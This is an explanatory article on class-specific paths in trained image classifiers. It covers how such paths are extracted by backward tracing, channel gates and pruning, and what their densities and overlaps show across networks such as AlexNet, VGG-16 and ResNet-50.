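# Class-specific paths in trained image classifiers: how their density and overlap change with depth and training

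## What is a class path, and why look for one?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "car wheel". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are trained on example pictures rather than programmed with rules for recognising a cat. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network, called weights, until the network returns the right labels for a large set of examples. The trained network may work very well, but training doesn't produce an explanation of how it works.

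A class path is the set of units and connections that a trained classifier needs in order to recognise one class, such as cats. The network might need nearly all of its connections for every class, in which case the paths for cats and trucks would both be almost the whole network. If the two paths are small and different, they can be studied separately, and it is worth asking where in the network they split and when in training the split appears.

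### Inside a convolutional classifier

Most work on class paths concerns convolutional networks, which are stacks of layers that each compute new numbers from those in the layer below. The smallest computing element is a unit, which outputs a single number, its activation. In a convolutional layer, a unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, multiplies each number in the patch by a weight and adds up the products. These weights form a filter. The network applies the same filter at every position in the image, so a filter that detects vertical edges can detect them anywhere. All the units that apply the same filter make up a channel, and a layer may have hundreds of channels.

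Each unit then passes the sum through a function called ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. This matters for paths because a unit at zero for a given image contributes nothing to the layer above. Pooling layers then shrink the grid by replacing each small block of activations with its largest value or its average. Near the end, many networks have fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. The last layer has one output unit per class, and the class whose unit has the highest value is the prediction. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers and add it back in further up.

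The same few datasets and networks recur across studies. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs only 32 pixels square, in ten and a hundred classes. The CIFAR-100 classes are grouped in fives into superclasses, such as flowers. ImageNet is much bigger, with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images in its usual version, and some of its classes are very similar, such as "tabby cat" and "tiger cat".

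LeNet is the small digit-reading network that LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) described. AlexNet, from 2012, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and VGG-16 has thirteen followed by three. ResNet-50 has fifty layers, in blocks of three with skip connections around them. The vision transformer has no convolutional stack. It cuts the image into patches and uses attention to update the numbers for each patch from those for all the others. AlexNet is old by the field's standards, but it is small enough to analyze completely, and Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) call it a "model organism" in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*.

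### Weights and synapses

The size of a path through a convolutional layer can be measured by counting either weights or synapses. A weight is one learned number, while a synapse is one connection between two particular units. Because the network reuses each filter across the image, one weight corresponds to many synapses.

A single 3 × 3 filter fits into a grey image of 6 × 6 pixels at 4 × 4 = 16 positions, so its channel has 16 units. The layer has 9 weights, but each unit has 9 incoming connections of its own, which makes 144 synapses, or 16 for every weight.

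Suppose that, for some image, only one of the 16 units matters and all nine of its inputs matter. The path through this layer then contains 9 of the 144 synapses (about 6%) but all 9 weights (100%). Both counts are correct, so the path's density depends on whether we count synapses or weights.

The same thing happens when we compare two paths. Suppose two images contain the same small shape, one at the top left and the other at the bottom right. If each image uses only the unit over the shape, the two paths share no synapses but use exactly the same weights. Two paths may therefore differ in their synapses because of where things are in the picture, but if they differ in their weights, the network is using different filters or different parts of them.

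Convolutional layers in real networks have far more synapses than weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 weights, or 34,848 weights in total, and applies each filter at 55 × 55 positions, which gives about 105 million synapses. Reusing weights this way is a large part of the reason for using convolution, and CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, the notes for a Stanford course, describes it as a way to vastly reduce the number of parameters. The problem doesn't arise in a fully connected layer, where each synapse has its own weight.

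### Image paths, class paths and the overall path

*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest set of definitions, building up from single images. An image path is the set of units, synapses and weights that together account for the network's prediction on one image. Qiu and colleagues find it by working backwards from the output unit of the predicted class, keeping only the inputs that contribute most at each step.

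An element is either in a path or not, so merging paths means taking their union. The class path for cats is the union of the image paths of all the cat pictures in the training set that the network labels correctly. The overall path is the union for all classes in the training set.

A class path built as a union of single-image paths can only grow as more images are added. A synapse that mattered for one odd photograph of a cat under a blanket stays in the cat path and counts as much as a synapse that mattered for every cat. Other researchers skip the single images and prune the network for a class directly. Pruning removes the weights, units or channels that a network can do without, usually to make it smaller and faster. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) score every connection in AlexNet by its average contribution to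 one class's output unit, then delete the lowest-scoring connections until accuracy for that class falls too far. The remaining connections form the class path, which they call a "circuit". This path tends to keep what matters for the typical cat, whereas a union includes whatever any cat required, so there is no reason to expect the two to be the same size.

The word "path" is slightly misleading because it suggests a line, while a class path is a subnetwork that branches and rejoins and may include thousands of units in one layer. Some papers do use the word literally. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) treats a path as a single chain of connections through the network. With three fully connected layers of 100 units each, a million chains lead from one input to one output. The *Complete Path Contribution* method picks out the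 strongest of these. It can also reveal things that a list of important units doesn't show, such as a unit in a digit classifier that is active but has almost no net effect because the chains leading up from it cancel out.

### Does every class use the whole network?

The question behind class paths comes from brain research and is older than the networks. Andrade and Konkle describe a range of possible answers, from a fully distributed code, in which every unit and synapse contributes to every category, to a fully modular one, in which each part of the system serves only one category.

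*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) reviews evidence for both views in human vision. Some regions of the visual cortex respond far more to faces than to anything else, others to bodies, scenes or written words, and brain damage can take away one kind of recognition while sparing others. These findings suggest that the visual system is modular. But most categories have no such region, and researchers can tell from a face region's activity which non-face object a person is looking at, which is hard to explain if the region is only for faces.

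Prince and colleagues address this problem by distinguishing whether part of a system contains information about a category from whether the system uses that part to recognise the category. Decoding experiments show the first, but testing the second requires intervening in the system. Their experiment uses ablation, which means switching off part of a network, typically by setting its activations to zero, and measuring what gets worse.

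One study took an AlexNet trained to tell images apart without class labels, and added an output stage to classify them into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It then identified units that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or words, and switched off one group at a time. The pattern of damage across the 1,000 classes was almost unrelated from one group to the next, with an average correlation of 0.02. If the code were fully distributed, one might expect switching off each group to hurt much the same classes. The output stage could also ignore most of its inputs. About 85% of its weights were close to zero, which lowered accuracy by roughly one point.

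This is good evidence against the fully distributed extreme, at least for that network. It is weaker evidence about individual classes, because faces and scenes are very different kinds of image. A network might well use separate parts for those but the same parts for two breeds of terrier.

On the intermediate view, called "routing", classes share their early processing and then gradually diverge. Prince and colleagues attribute this to ReLU, which passes only positive activations forward, so what a unit responds to also determines which images send a signal through it. Units tuned to different content therefore send different images along partly different routes, which separate further with each layer.

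Common sense suggests this too. Edges and patches of colour help in recognising nearly anything, so learning a separate edge detector for each class would be wasteful, whereas a whisker detector is of little use for recognising trucks. Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) built this assumption into their method in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*. For each CIFAR-10 class, they kept every filter in the lower layers of VGG-16 and removed filters only from the last six convolutional layers.

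Class paths are useful because the three views make different, measurable predictions about them. If the code is fully distributed, the paths of any two classes should coincide at every depth. If it is fully modular, they should be disjoint from the start, and if routing is right, their overlap should start high and fall with depth. The most recent figures, from Andrade and colleagues for AlexNet, fit the routing view, with the median connection in the sixth layer belonging to the paths of only 3 classes out of 1,000. It is unclear how far such figures can be trusted, because the extraction method considerably affects both the size of a path and its overlap with others.

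### From software to networks

Qiu and colleagues borrowed the idea from software engineering. A program contains branches, points where the data determine what it does next, and the sequence of steps it takes on a given run is its execution path. In *Efficient Path Profiling*, Ball and Larus (1996) described a way to count, with little extra computation, how often a program takes each path through a routine. In *Programs Follow Paths*, Ball and Larus (1999) reported that between 10 and 100 paths accounted for 90% of the executed instructions in most of the standard test programs they measured, although each program contained more than four billion possible paths.

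Paths were also useful for finding faults. *Programs Follow Paths* gives the example of a program that stores years as two digits and calculates people's ages. When run in 1998, the program never takes the path for customers who are under 15 and have finished college, because there are none. In 2001, the same customers' ages come out negative, so the program treats them all as under 15 and starts taking that path. Comparing the paths from the two runs shows where the bug is.

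Qiu and colleagues wanted to use paths in a similar way to detect adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network gives the wrong label. If the network labels an altered photograph of a cat "car wheel", the photograph's image path may differ from the paths of ordinary images, and that difference might reveal the attack.

Other researchers looked for paths in classifiers before Andrade and Konkle. In 2018 Wang, Su and colleagues, inspired by pruning, attached an adjustable gate to every channel in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*. For one image at a time, they then searched for the few channels that the network needed to keep its prediction. Their stated reason was that people can't rely on a system for medical diagnosis or driving if they have no idea how it reaches its decisions. Later that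 year, Yu and colleagues had the more practical aim of cutting out the path for a single class to get a much smaller network that only detects that class, such as "cat". In 2019 Qiu and colleagues introduced paths that could be merged, which the graded gates of Wang and colleagues did not directly allow. Andrade and Konkle's work builds on *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, in which Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) pruned networks to isolate the part that computes a single feature.

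A program either executes a step or doesn't, so its path can be recorded exactly. A convolutional network, by contrast, carries out essentially the same multiplications for every image, and many of them make a small difference to the result. Researchers therefore have to choose how large a contribution must be to count, and which images to measure it on. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), the subnetworks that existing methods find depend strongly on the images used to find them, and often fail to carry over to images of a different kind.

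## How can a path be traced backwards from the predicted class?

When a network labels a photograph "cat", the value of the cat unit in its last layer is a sum of contributions from the layer below. Qiu and colleagues trace what they call the image's "effective path" by keeping the few largest contributions that make up a set share of this sum. They repeat this for each unit those contributions came from, down to the first layer. The method requires no extra training, only one pass of the image through the network and arithmetic on the recorded activations.

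### The rule for one unit

The contribution of input $k$ to a unit is the input's activation $x_k$ times its weight $w_k$. Let $y$ be the unit's value before ReLU, and let θ be a threshold between 0 and 1. The method looks for the smallest set $K$ of inputs whose contributions add up to at least θ times $y$:

$$\min_{K} |K| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k \in K} x_k w_k \;\ge\; \theta y$$

This is easy to solve. Rank the contributions from largest to smallest, and take them from the top until their sum reaches the threshold.

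Suppose the cat unit has the value 10, and its five inputs contribute 4, 3, 2.5, 1.5 and −1. With θ = 0.5, the kept contributions must add up to at least 5, so the path keeps the two largest inputs (4 + 3 = 7). With θ = 0.9, they must add up to at least 9, which takes three inputs (4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5). Even with θ = 1, the path keeps only the four positive inputs, which add up to 11.

The ranking uses the product of activation and weight, which can give a very different order from activation alone. Suppose the five inputs, A to E, have activations of 2, 1, 5, 3 and 2 and weights of 2, 3, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. C is the most active, but it comes third because its weight is small. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the original method, gives an example in which a unit with an activation of only 0.1 enters the path. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) instead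 keeps every unit or channel whose activation is above a threshold. This is simpler, but it can include very active units that have little to do with the predicted class.

### One layer further down

The next step treats each kept unit as the cat unit was treated. A kept unit has a positive activation, so ReLU left its value alone, and the value to account for is simply the activation. Suppose the layer below has four units, P to S, with activations 1, 2, 1 and 4, which contribute as follows:

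| Unit below | Contribution to A (value 2) | Contribution to B (value 1) | Contribution to C (value 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| S | −0.4 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

With θ = 0.5, only A and B are in the path so far. Contributions to A must total at least 1, which requires both P and Q (0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7). Contributions to B must total at least 0.5, and Q alone supplies 0.6. The path through this layer therefore consists of units P and Q and three synapses: P to A, Q to A and Q to B. The synapse from P to B is excluded because it lowers B's value, even though both its ends are in the path. S is not in the path, although it is the most active unit in the layer.

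With θ = 0.9, C joins the path. A now needs P, Q and R, while B and C each need Q and S. The path includes all four units and seven synapses instead of three. A higher threshold keeps more inputs to each unit on the path and so leaves more units to trace back from. These effects can compound over many layers.

The threshold θ selects inputs at each unit separately, so it isn't the share of the decision that the whole path explains. A path with θ = 0.5 doesn't necessarily account for half of the final value. In the example, A and B supply 7 of the cat unit's 10. If A and B received only the signals along the path, their values would fall to 1.7 and 0.6, and the cat unit would get 1.7 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.2. Each further layer can lower this again. Ignoring biases (constants that units add to their sums), a path through eight layers might preserve as little as 0.5⁸ of the original value, or about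 0.4%. The label could still be right, since it depends only on which class unit has the highest value.

### Convolution, pooling and skip connections

In a convolutional layer, the method ranks only the inputs in a unit's receptive field, the small patch of the layer below that feeds it. For a unit in AlexNet's first layer, it ranks 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 products. Qiu and colleagues in effect treat each unit as a tiny fully connected layer.

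Units in the same channel share their weights, so a path can contain fewer weights than synapses. Suppose a 3 × 3 filter has its weights numbered 1 to 9. At one position in the image, a unit keeps the inputs on weights 1, 5 and 9, and at another position a second unit keeps those on weights 2 and 5. The path then contains five synapses but only four weights, because both units use weight 5. A weight belongs to the path if any of its many synapses does, so density should be higher for weights than for synapses, and Qiu and colleagues found this in ResNet-50.

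Pooling layers have no learned weights, but the same rule works with small changes. In max pooling, the path keeps only the largest input. For average pooling, Qiu and colleagues treat the layer as a convolution with equal weights, so the path adds the largest activations first. If a block has activations 6, 3, 2 and 1, the path under max pooling keeps only the 6, whatever the threshold. Under average pooling with θ = 0.5, it also keeps only the 6, which is half of the total of 12. With θ = 0.9, the kept activations must sum to at least 10.8, so the path keeps the first three.

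With a skip connection, a unit's output goes both to the next layer and to a later one. The path includes the unit if tracing back from either layer selects it. A unit can therefore be in the path even if it isn't important to the layers in between.

### Merging the paths of many images

An image path is a list of yes-or-no entries, one for each unit, synapse and weight. Qiu and colleagues build class paths and the overall path by taking unions of these lists. A merged path takes no more space than a single image path, and Gan and colleagues point out that you can add a new image's path without recomputing the old ones.

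The drawback of a union is that it can only grow. If three ordinary cat pictures use the synapses {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}, their union has four synapses. A fourth, very odd picture that uses {5, 6, 7, 8} doubles the size of the class path, and adding more ordinary cat pictures cannot shrink it again.

With enough images, a class path will include synapses that matter for only a few of them, even if none of the images is very odd. If a synapse matters for a random 1% of cat pictures, the chance that it has entered the class path is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 100 pictures, and nearly 100% after 1,000. ImageNet has roughly 1,200 training images per class, so you can't tell from the finished path whether a synapse mattered for every cat picture or for one in a hundred.

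Gan and colleagues found that class paths start to level off in size at around 100 images and don't grow to fill the network as more images are added. So the size of a class path probably doesn't depend only on how many images went into it, at least once there are a few hundred. Comparing a class path built from 50 images with one built from 1,000 is still risky.

### How much of the network do all the paths cover?

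With θ = 0.5, Qiu and colleagues report the following synapse densities for the overall path:

| Network | Synapses in the overall path |
|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 13.8% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| AlexNet | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% |
| Inception-v4 | 41.7% |

These figures are surprisingly low for unions over entire training sets. In AlexNet, about four fifths of the synapses were never among the top contributors for any training image. When Qiu and colleagues merged ResNet-50's class paths one at a time, the density rose quickly over the first 50 or so classes and much more slowly over the remaining 950.

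The four fifths of AlexNet outside the paths may still affect its predictions. Above the first layer, the inputs to a layer have usually been through ReLU, so they are never negative. A synapse with a negative weight can then only make a negative or zero contribution, so it can't enter a path for any image or θ. If half of a layer's synapses have negative weights, its density can't exceed 50%. Inception-v4's 41.7% might therefore be most of what the method could have selected.

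The networks also had different tasks, so the table isn't a clean comparison of architectures. LeNet-5 classified images into ten digits, and AlexNet into a thousand kinds of object.

### Choosing the threshold

All of these densities depend on θ. When Qiu and colleagues varied it, paths at θ = 0.3 were about a tenth of the size of paths at θ = 1. So by changing only θ, a researcher could report that a network uses a very small or a fairly large part of itself for an image.

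They chose 0.5 because adversarial examples could be detected about equally well with any θ from 0.5 to 1, and the smallest value in that range saved time and storage. Gan and colleagues also chose 0.5, after finding that detection was worse at both 0.1 and 0.9. They attribute the drop at 0.9 to greater overlap between the paths of different classes when θ is high. This is a problem for measuring how separate the classes are, because the result depends partly on a threshold that was tuned for detecting adversarial examples.

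One alternative is to choose the threshold based on how well the path performs. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracts class paths from vision transformers and sets its thresholds so that the path retains over 80% of the full network's performance. The 80% is also a choice, but it is based on behaviour and means the same thing in two different networks.

### How long it takes

Qiu and colleagues compared the time needed for one image with that of the earlier method of Wang, Su and colleagues, which learns a gate for every channel:

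| Network | Effective path | Effective path, last layers only | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.43 s | 0.43 s | 106.4 s |
| ResNet-50 | 68.3 s | 0.83 s | 406.3 s |

Extracting the effective path is about 70 times faster for AlexNet but only 6 times faster for ResNet-50. The path keeps more units in deeper networks, and the method has to rank the inputs of each one. Tracing only the last few layers saves most of the time and was enough to detect most attacks, but it can't show how paths change from the first layer to the last.

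A class path requires many images, so even these times add up. Processing the 1.2 million ImageNet training images one after another on one machine would take about 20 days for AlexNet and over two and a half years for ResNet-50. In practice, researchers spread the work over many processors. Ptolemy-DL, the public code for the follow-up method, includes ready-made class paths and a warning that generating them "usually takes a long time".

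Gan and colleagues looked for ways to make extraction fast enough to run alongside the classifier. In ordinary software, extraction took 15.4 times as long as classification for AlexNet and 50.7 times for ResNet-50. Most of the extra time comes from storing and sorting the contributions, although the units in the path are generally fewer than 5% of the total, even with θ = 0.9. One of their variants replaces the running sum with a fixed cutoff, which avoids sorting. Another works forwards, picking the most active units in each layer as soon as the layer has finished. On specially designed hardware, the two changes together added 2.1% to AlexNet's running time.

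The forward variant selects units before the network has made a prediction, so the selection can't depend on the predicted class. The same is true of the activation threshold that Ben Hmida and colleagues use, which takes 15 to 25 milliseconds per image on ResNet-20, a much smaller network than ResNet-50. The slow backward version is therefore the relevant one for studying class paths.

### What the method leaves out

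The most serious omission is inhibition, or contributions that lower a unit's value. Removing a negative contribution from a set makes the set smaller and its sum larger, so the smallest set that reaches a positive threshold never contains one. In the first example, E lowered the cat unit's value by 1, so no choice of θ could add E to the path. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses a more elaborate score for each unit's share in the final output, but also keeps only units with positive scores.

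This matters because the network predicts "cat" when the cat unit has a higher value than the dog unit, which may be because something lowered the dog unit's value. Suppose a fur detector contributes 8 to both units, while a whisker detector contributes 2 to the cat unit and −3 to the dog unit. The cat unit's value is then 10 and the dog unit's is 5, and the whisker detector accounts for the whole difference. With θ = 0.5, the path for "cat" contains only the fur detector, since 8 is more than half of 10. A path traced back from the dog unit would also contain only the fur detector. The method therefore finds what makes the cat unit's value high, but not what makes it higher than the dog unit's.

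Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) make both parts of this criticism in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that effective paths are incomplete, because they miss important negative contributions, and imprecise, because they include units that have a large value for any input. The fur detector would be one of these units if most of the training pictures showed furry animals.

Zhang and colleagues correct for this by comparing each unit's activation with its own average over the training set. Suppose the fur detector has an activation of 4 for this picture and 3.9 on average, with a weight of 2, while the whisker detector has an activation of 2 against an average of 0.5, with a weight of 1. Multiplying each difference by its weight gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the fur detector and 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 for the whisker detector, so the whisker detector now ranks first. They also trace negative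 contributions back through the network. For each image, they record only the sign of each contribution, and they add up these signs over all the images.

Adding contributions across images instead of taking a union also limits the effect of an unusual cat picture. A synapse that mattered for only one picture has a total close to zero, while one that mattered for every picture has a large total, so a researcher can discard the small ones. But if a synapse raises the output for half of the images and lowers it for the other half, its contributions can cancel out, even if it mattered every time. The method is also slow, taking about 550 seconds for a single image on ResNet18 or 45 seconds per image in a batch, and it still needs a threshold to decide which contributions are too small to follow.

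## How can a path be found by switching parts of the network off?

Researchers can also look for a path by switching off part of the network, running an image through the rest, and checking whether the output stays nearly the same. If it does, the path doesn't need that part. Removing an inhibitory connection can change the output as much as removing an excitatory one, so a path found this way can include inhibitory connections, which backward tracing can never select.

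VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional channels, each of which can be on or off, and no computer can try all 2⁴²²⁴ combinations. Every method therefore needs a shortcut, and different shortcuts produce paths of very different sizes.

### A gate on every channel

The gates that Wang and colleagues attach to the channels work like dials rather than switches. Each gate is a number λ that multiplies its channel's output, so 1 leaves the channel unchanged and 0 switches it off. Because a gate can take any value in between, Wang and colleagues can adjust all the gates at once by gradient descent, the procedure of small corrective steps that also trains networks. The network's own weights stay fixed. For a single image $x$, the gates should minimise

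$$L\big(f(x),\, f(x;\lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k| \quad \text{with every } \lambda_k \ge 0$$

Here $f(x)$ is the full network's list of class probabilities and $f(x;\lambda)$ is the gated network's list. $L$ is the cross-entropy, which grows as the second list departs from the first. The other term is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to each gate's value, and Wang and colleagues set its weight γ to 0.05. Neither term uses the correct label, so if the full network mistakes a cat for a dog, the gates preserve "dog".

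An L1 penalty pulls a gate down with the same force however small the gate is, so the gates on useless channels can reach exactly zero. A gate stays above zero only if lowering it further would increase the mismatch more than it would reduce the penalty.

In the earlier example, the fur detector adds 8 to both the cat unit and the dog unit, while the whisker detector adds 2 to one and −3 to the other. If cat and dog are the only classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two values, and the fur detector has no effect on that. The penalty drives its gate to zero and leaves the whisker gate at about 0.8. Backward tracing kept only the fur detector, so the two methods give paths with nothing in common. (If trucks were a third class, the fur detector would matter to the gates again.)

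The gates start at 1 and go through 30 steps of gradient descent on the same image. After each step, Wang and colleagues clip the gates to between 0 and 10. They allow values above 1 so that the remaining channels can make up for the missing ones. Among the steps that leave the network's top prediction unchanged, they choose the one with the lowest total loss and keep its gates. If there is no such step, they reset every gate to 1, and the image path is the whole network.

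Across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the average image path kept 13.51% of the channels in VGG-16. Wang and colleagues compared this with two simpler procedures, which rank the parts of the network by the size of their weights or activations, remove the lowest 2% at a time and stop when the top prediction changes. Those kept 89.23% and 88.77%. The gap is large, but the simpler procedures had to stop at the first changed prediction and couldn't turn up the remaining channels to compensate. In the supplementary material to their paper, Wang, Su and colleagues report similar results for two other networks, with paths that kept 22.43% of channels in AlexNet and 12.02% of block outputs in ResNet-50.

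These densities also depend on the optimizer settings. Wang and colleagues use momentum, which carries most of each step over into the next, so the gates fall slowly at first and then faster. With their step size, the gate on a channel that has no effect needs 29 of the 30 steps to fall from 1 to 0. After 25 steps it would still be at about 0.17, and the channel would count as part of the path. The gates' starting values matter too. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) found that gates with random starting values drift much further from the units that were active in the full network. This is part of their wider objection that pruning can find irrelevant paths.

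### One set of gates for a whole class

Gates learned on single images give a separate path for each image. *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork* (Wang, Hu and Su, 2019) gets a class path directly by learning one set of gates from about 1,000 images of the class and about 1,000 of other classes. The gated network only has to reproduce the full network's yes-or-no decision on whether an image belongs to that class. Five passes through the images take roughly 10,000 runs, compared with 30,000 for gating 1,000 images one at a time. An unusual image also distorts the path less than it would in a union of single-image paths, because a channel stays in the path only if it improves the average over all the images by enough to outweigh the penalty.

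In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) applied this idea using masks that turn each node fully on or off. Zhang learned masks for 100 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer with 74,160 nodes, mostly single activations with some larger groups. The masked network has to preserve whether the class scores higher than its strongest competitor, so the path for "cat" can include a node that lowers the score for "dog".

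Zhang also replaced a switched-off node's activation with its average over many images, because setting it to zero can give the next layer an input that it never normally receives. Nodes outside the path therefore still pass on a constant, but it carries no information about the particular image. Transformers also have normalisation layers, which rescale activations, so removing some nodes can amplify the others. Zhang limited this amplification, whereas the 2018 gates could multiply a channel by as much as 10.

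The average class path contained 15.0% of the nodes. The learned paths agreed with the full network on about 90% of test images, compared with at most 67.9% for random paths of the same size. About half of the test images showed the class in question, so a path that always output "no" would have scored around 50%. Path size depends on the level of agreement required. For the American alligator, lowering the requirement from 0.72 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, cut the path from 16.7% to 15.8% of the nodes.

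### Scoring connections and deleting the weakest

Learning gates takes many runs. It would be quicker to score every connection once and delete the ones with the lowest scores. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez do this for a single feature, usually the output of one filter in the middle of a network. They score kernels, where a kernel is the slice of a filter that connects one input channel to one output channel. The score that worked best was

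$$S = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h,w} \left| a_{h,w} \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}} \right|$$

where $a_{h,w}$ is the kernel's output at one of the $H \times W$ positions and $f$ is the value of the feature. The gradient, $\partial f / \partial a$, measures how fast the feature changes as the kernel's output changes. If the output is 2 and the gradient is 1.5, setting the output to zero should change the feature by about 3. One run forwards and one run backwards give this estimate for every kernel at once, while switching kernels off one by one would take a separate run for each.

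The estimate assumes that the feature changes linearly with each activation, which is sometimes badly wrong. Suppose a max pooling layer passes the larger of two activations, 5 and 4.9, directly to the feature. The gradient is 1 for the larger and 0 for the smaller, so their scores are 5 and 0. But removing the larger one changes the feature by only 0.1, because the smaller one takes its place.

Hamblin and colleagues add up the scores over 2,000 images, keep the highest-scoring kernels and set the rest to zero. They don't retrain the remaining kernels, so the path consists of weights that the full network already has. Scores that use gradients worked better than ranking by weight size alone. In an extreme case, they cut the kernels preceding one AlexNet filter from 12,864 to 13, few enough to draw in a diagram, and the filter's responses remained highly correlated with the original ones.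 The filter responded mainly to a magenta dot at the middle right of its field of view.

Andrade and Konkle extend the method to the 1,000 output units of AlexNet, one for each class, and score individual weights. For the cat unit, they multiply the signal through each weight by the cat unit's gradient and average the product over a few images. Four images per class were enough to make the ranking stable. Hamblin and colleagues take the absolute value before averaging, so strong inhibition counts as important. Andrade and Konkle don't describe this step. Without it, the connections that lower the cat unit's value get the lowest scores and are removed first.

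They prune the fully connected layers first, from the lowest score upwards, until accuracy falls below a threshold. Then they do the same to the convolutional layers. At every level of pruning they also adjust a constant added to the cat unit's value, because removing connections can raise or lower that value for all images alike.

To measure accuracy, Andrade and Konkle run the pruned network and replace the full network's value for the cat unit with the pruned network's value. The other 999 values still come from the full network. "Circuit substitution accuracy" is the share of cat pictures labeled "cat", minus the share of other pictures wrongly labeled "cat". Andrade and Konkle use 20 images per class to decide how far to prune, and 30 new ones to test the result. On the new images, the class paths averaged 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network.

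### How much of AlexNet does one class need?

Andrade and Konkle report an average "sparsity" of 45.3% but don't say whether this is the share of connections they removed or the share they kept. The share removed seems more likely to me, because they describe trying increasing sparsities until accuracy falls too far. The average class path would then keep 54.7% of the connections. However, Hamblin and colleagues, whose method they extend, use "sparsity" for the share kept, so a circuit with a sparsity of 0.1 has 10% of its kernels. On either reading, the average class path keeps about half of the connections. The standard deviation is 16.2 points, so some classes need many more connections than others.

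In an earlier report from the same project, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) found that the median class needed only 5.0% of connections to reach 85% of the full network's score. That is about a tenth of the density in the later report, for fairly similar performance. The 2026 method of Andrade and colleagues, which prunes positive and negative connections separately, gives 6%. A working path sets only an upper limit on what a class needs, since a better search might find a smaller one. The low figures are therefore more informative than the high one, provided that the accuracy measure is sound.

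The measure may be unreliable. In the earlier report, accuracy rose as connections were removed. For the median class, it peaked at 188% of the full network's level, with 13.3% of connections left. The researchers suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between classes. Pruning may instead have made the target unit more active for every image.

Suppose the test set has 20 cat pictures and 19,980 others, and the full network labels 11 of the cats and 10 of the others as cats. If the error rate is a share of all the non-cat pictures, the score is 55% − 0.05%, or about 55%. Raising the cat unit's value for all images until the network labels 18 of the cats and 600 of the others as cats would lift the score to 90% − 3% = 87%, although only 18 of the 618 "cat" answers would be right. Removing inhibitory connections could have this effect, and so could the adjustable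 constant, which Andrade and Konkle choose to maximise the score.

The order of pruning affects comparisons between layers. Pruning starts with the fully connected layers, which can use up most of the accuracy loss that the threshold allows. The convolutional layers can then be pruned less, so the path may look sparse near the output partly because pruning began there.

Andrade and Konkle also computed the Jaccard similarity of every pair of class paths. Some classes had clearly separate paths, but most had very similar ones, and the earlier report gives overlaps ranging from under 1% to over 99%. They conclude that the code is "semi-modular", with a good deal of shared circuitry. Paths this large would overlap considerably even by chance, since two random halves of a network have an average Jaccard similarity of about one third.

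### Does the path depend on the pictures?

Even if four images are enough to stabilise a ranking, four quite different photographs might give a different path. *Certified Circuits* describes a test for this, which repeats the extraction many times, each time on a random subset of the images, and counts how often each unit gets into the path. It keeps only the units that are nearly always included. For the class "African crocodile", a unit that responded to teeth passed this test and one that responded to birds did not.

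The vote comes with a mathematical guarantee. If each run leaves out an image with probability $p$, and a unit has to be in the path in more than a share τ of runs, the unit's place is safe against any $r$ changes to the set of images, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p$ = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, this gives $r$ = 5. The unit would stay in the path after adding, removing or replacing any five images, with a confidence that depends on the number of runs. The resulting paths were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on images unlike those used for extraction, and had up to 41% fewer units. The guarantee covers only stability, so a water detector will also pass the vote if nearly every crocodile photograph contains water.

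### A small network for a single class

To build their one-class detectors, Yu and colleagues pruned filters only in the last six convolutional layers of VGG-16. They ranked the filters by multiplying each one's average activation by the average size of its gradient. They kept the top 10% in each layer, or 52 of 512 filters, and found that accuracy collapsed when they kept fewer. They didn't retrain the network, but they set the constants in its output layer to zero because the old values no longer suited the pruned network.

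For the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the small networks recognised 98.6% of the images of their own class on average and wrongly accepted 11.0% of the others. Among 1,000 images with 100 from each class, a detector would therefore accept about 99 images of its own class and 99 of other classes, so about half of its positive answers would be wrong. The file shrank from 59.0 to 11.4 megabytes.

The 10% figure applies only to filters in the pruned layers. Including the untouched lower layers, the path has about 35% of the network's filters. A weight between two pruned layers remains only if the filters at both its ends do, so only about 1% of those weights remain.

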